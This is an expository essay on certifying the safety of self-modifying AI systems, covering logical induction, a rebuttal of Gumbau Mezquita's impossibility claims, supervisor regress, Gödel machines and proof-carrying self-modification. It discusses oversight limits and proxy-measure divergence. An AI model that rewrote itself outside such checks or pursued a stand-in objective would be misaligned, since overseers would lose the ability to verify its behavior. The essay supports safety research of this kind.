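A checker that can't wait for a computation to finish might still assign a probability to the result. Ordinary probability theory doesn't explain how to do this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Under that assumption, anyone who knows a program's code and input also knows its output.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed *logical induction*, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each day, the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement, such as "this program prints 7". A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Traders are polynomial-time procedures that buy and sell at these prices. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited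 loss. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that computes such prices but is far too slow for practical use.

Any lasting pattern in the errors would give some trader a way to make money, so the prices must eventually account for it. This leads to several guarantees:

- The price of each statement approaches a limit, which is 1 if the system S proves the statement and 0 if S refutes it. If S does neither, the limit lies strictly in between.
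- If a fast procedure lists one provable statement per day, the price of each day's statement approaches 1, even if the proofs take far longer than a day to find.
- If no fast method predicts the digits of π better than chance, the price of a statement about a digit that is too far along to calculate approaches 10%.

Logical inductors also come to trust their future probabilities. Roughly, if they expect to assign a statement a probability of at least 90% later, they already assign it about 90% or more. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because a probability just below 1 isn't a proof.

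They can also deal with a program that does the opposite of the verdict. Suppose there is one such program per day, and each does X exactly when that day's price for "this program does X" is below 50 cents. The prices then approach 50 cents. That is a reasonable answer, since no checker of this kind can get the question right, but it doesn't certify what any of the programs will do.

All of these guarantees hold only in the limit. If someone replaces the prices for the first trillion days with arbitrary numbers, the market is still a logical inductor, since the traders can win only a limited amount in a trillion days. A price of 99 cents for "this program is safe" on any given day therefore gives no bound on the probability of error.

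A better analysis can't give a general deadline either. If someone could compute, for every statement, a day after which its price stays within 10 cents of its limit, a checker could wait for that day and answer "yes" if the price was above 50 cents and "no" otherwise. It would be right about every statement that S proves or refutes. But one could then write a program r that applies this procedure to the statement "r prints 1", and then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Since r stops, S can prove what it prints by following the run, yet the checker's answer is wrong, so no one can compute such a day for every statement.

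### Does a change cancel the certificate?

Gumbau Mezquita claims that a safety certificate can't survive self-modification unless the system's behavior has stopped changing. He considers an update rule that turns each program into its next version. His theorem is that, for certain update rules, no procedure can decide for every program whether the update preserves the program's status as safe or unsafe. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping that status. He infers that no procedure can determine whether the next version of a program already known to be safe will also be safe.

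This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. The requirement is that the program answer every input, and the update removes all answers except the one to input 0, so the new version always violates the requirement. Whether the status stays the same therefore depends only on whether the old version already violated it, which is undecidable in general. But if the checker has established that the old version complied, it can conclude that the new version won't.

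No procedure can decide, for every compliant program, whether its next version also complies. Suppose a program must print 0 on input 0, and an update makes the new version treat input 0 as the old one treated input 1. Knowing that the old version complied doesn't help the checker, because the requirement didn't cover input 1. Like Rice's theorem, this result is about all programs, so there may still be a simple proof that a particular agent's next version complies.

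A system can also be certified while it keeps changing. Consider a program that prints the squares of all numbers up to n and raises n by one every night. Each version does something new, but a single invariant is enough to certify that no future version will delete files. The invariant is that the code contains no instruction for deleting files and the update changes only n. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the update rule can avoid his theorem, but with some loss of capacity for self-improvement. The size of that loss depends on the restriction. An agent that may rewrite all of its reasoning, but not the program that carries out its commands, can still improve a great deal.

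He also points out that checking takes time, so a system that starts using each new version immediately will run uncertified code for a while. The alternative he presents is to stop the system until the checker finishes. But the old version already has a certificate, so it can usually keep running while the checker examines the new one. If the checker abstains, the old version stays in place.

### Who checks the checker?

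Gumbau Mezquita also argues that every finite chain of AI supervisors ends with an uncertified one. If a second system checks the first, a third has to check the second, and so on. He says a supervisor weaker than the system it checks will miss some violations, while one strong enough to catch them all will be just as hard to certify as that system.

His argument about weak supervisors assumes that they observe only the system's behavior on a limited set of inputs. This fits testing, but a checker that reads code can certify behavior on infinitely many inputs. A weak checker can also check a proof that a much stronger system has found, or question a prover.

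The theorem about strong supervisors assumes that each supervisor modifies itself under an update rule that can turn a correct supervisor into an incorrect one. Supervisors don't have to work this way. The checker at the top of the chain can be a proof checker of a few thousand lines that never changes. A particular program may also be certifiable even if it can run arbitrary computations.

Part of the regress is real, because someone has to believe that the proof checker works, that the hardware runs it correctly and that the axioms are consistent. But people can examine these assumptions once, because the list doesn't grow with the capability of the system at the bottom of the chain.

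### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, which *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes as an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code once it finds a suitable proof. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its environment and a measure of success called *utility*. While it works, it also searches for a proof that switching to some new code would bring higher expected utility than continuing the search, and it switches when it finds one.

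Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't exclude such a machine. The theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right verdict on every program, but the Gödel machine can skip any change it finds no proof for, so it will miss some improvements, perhaps most.

For a simple safety requirement, people can certify the whole series of versions in advance. Suppose each version must never do X, and must hand over control only to a program that comes with a proof in S that it meets this same requirement. A proof in S can establish this for a particular version from its code, because the requirement doesn't include the claim that proofs in S are correct. People who believe S is consistent can then reason from each version to the next. The first version meets the requirement, so the second comes with a proof that it does too. Since S is consistent, that proof can't certify a program that does X or hands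 over control without a valid proof. The same reasoning applies to every later version, however capable.

The machine can't draw this conclusion within S, because S can't prove its own consistency, but it can follow the rule without drawing the conclusion. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* makes a similar proposal for programming languages in which a program can modify itself while running. If every modification has to carry a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system. This extends proof-carrying code from programs that arrive from outside to changes a program makes to itself.

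The Löbian obstacle returns if the machine tries to prove that a change is an *improvement*. The expected utility of new code depends on the actions that later versions will take based on their own proofs. To conclude that those actions will be good, the machine has to assume that whatever its own system proves is true. It can still make changes whose benefits it can establish directly, such as replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one that gives the same results.

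A proof also covers only the utility that someone has written down. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that a system's true score can fall because a stand-in measure differs from the real objective, even if the system never modifies its goals.

Current self-improving systems change themselves without first proving that the changes are improvements. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code, producing a family tree of versions in which those that score well on programming tests are favored. They found that an agent's test score can be a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve, and they propose a measure based on the biological idea of a *clade*, an ancestor together with all its descendants. This measure can help to choose which version to develop further, but it doesn't certify that version.
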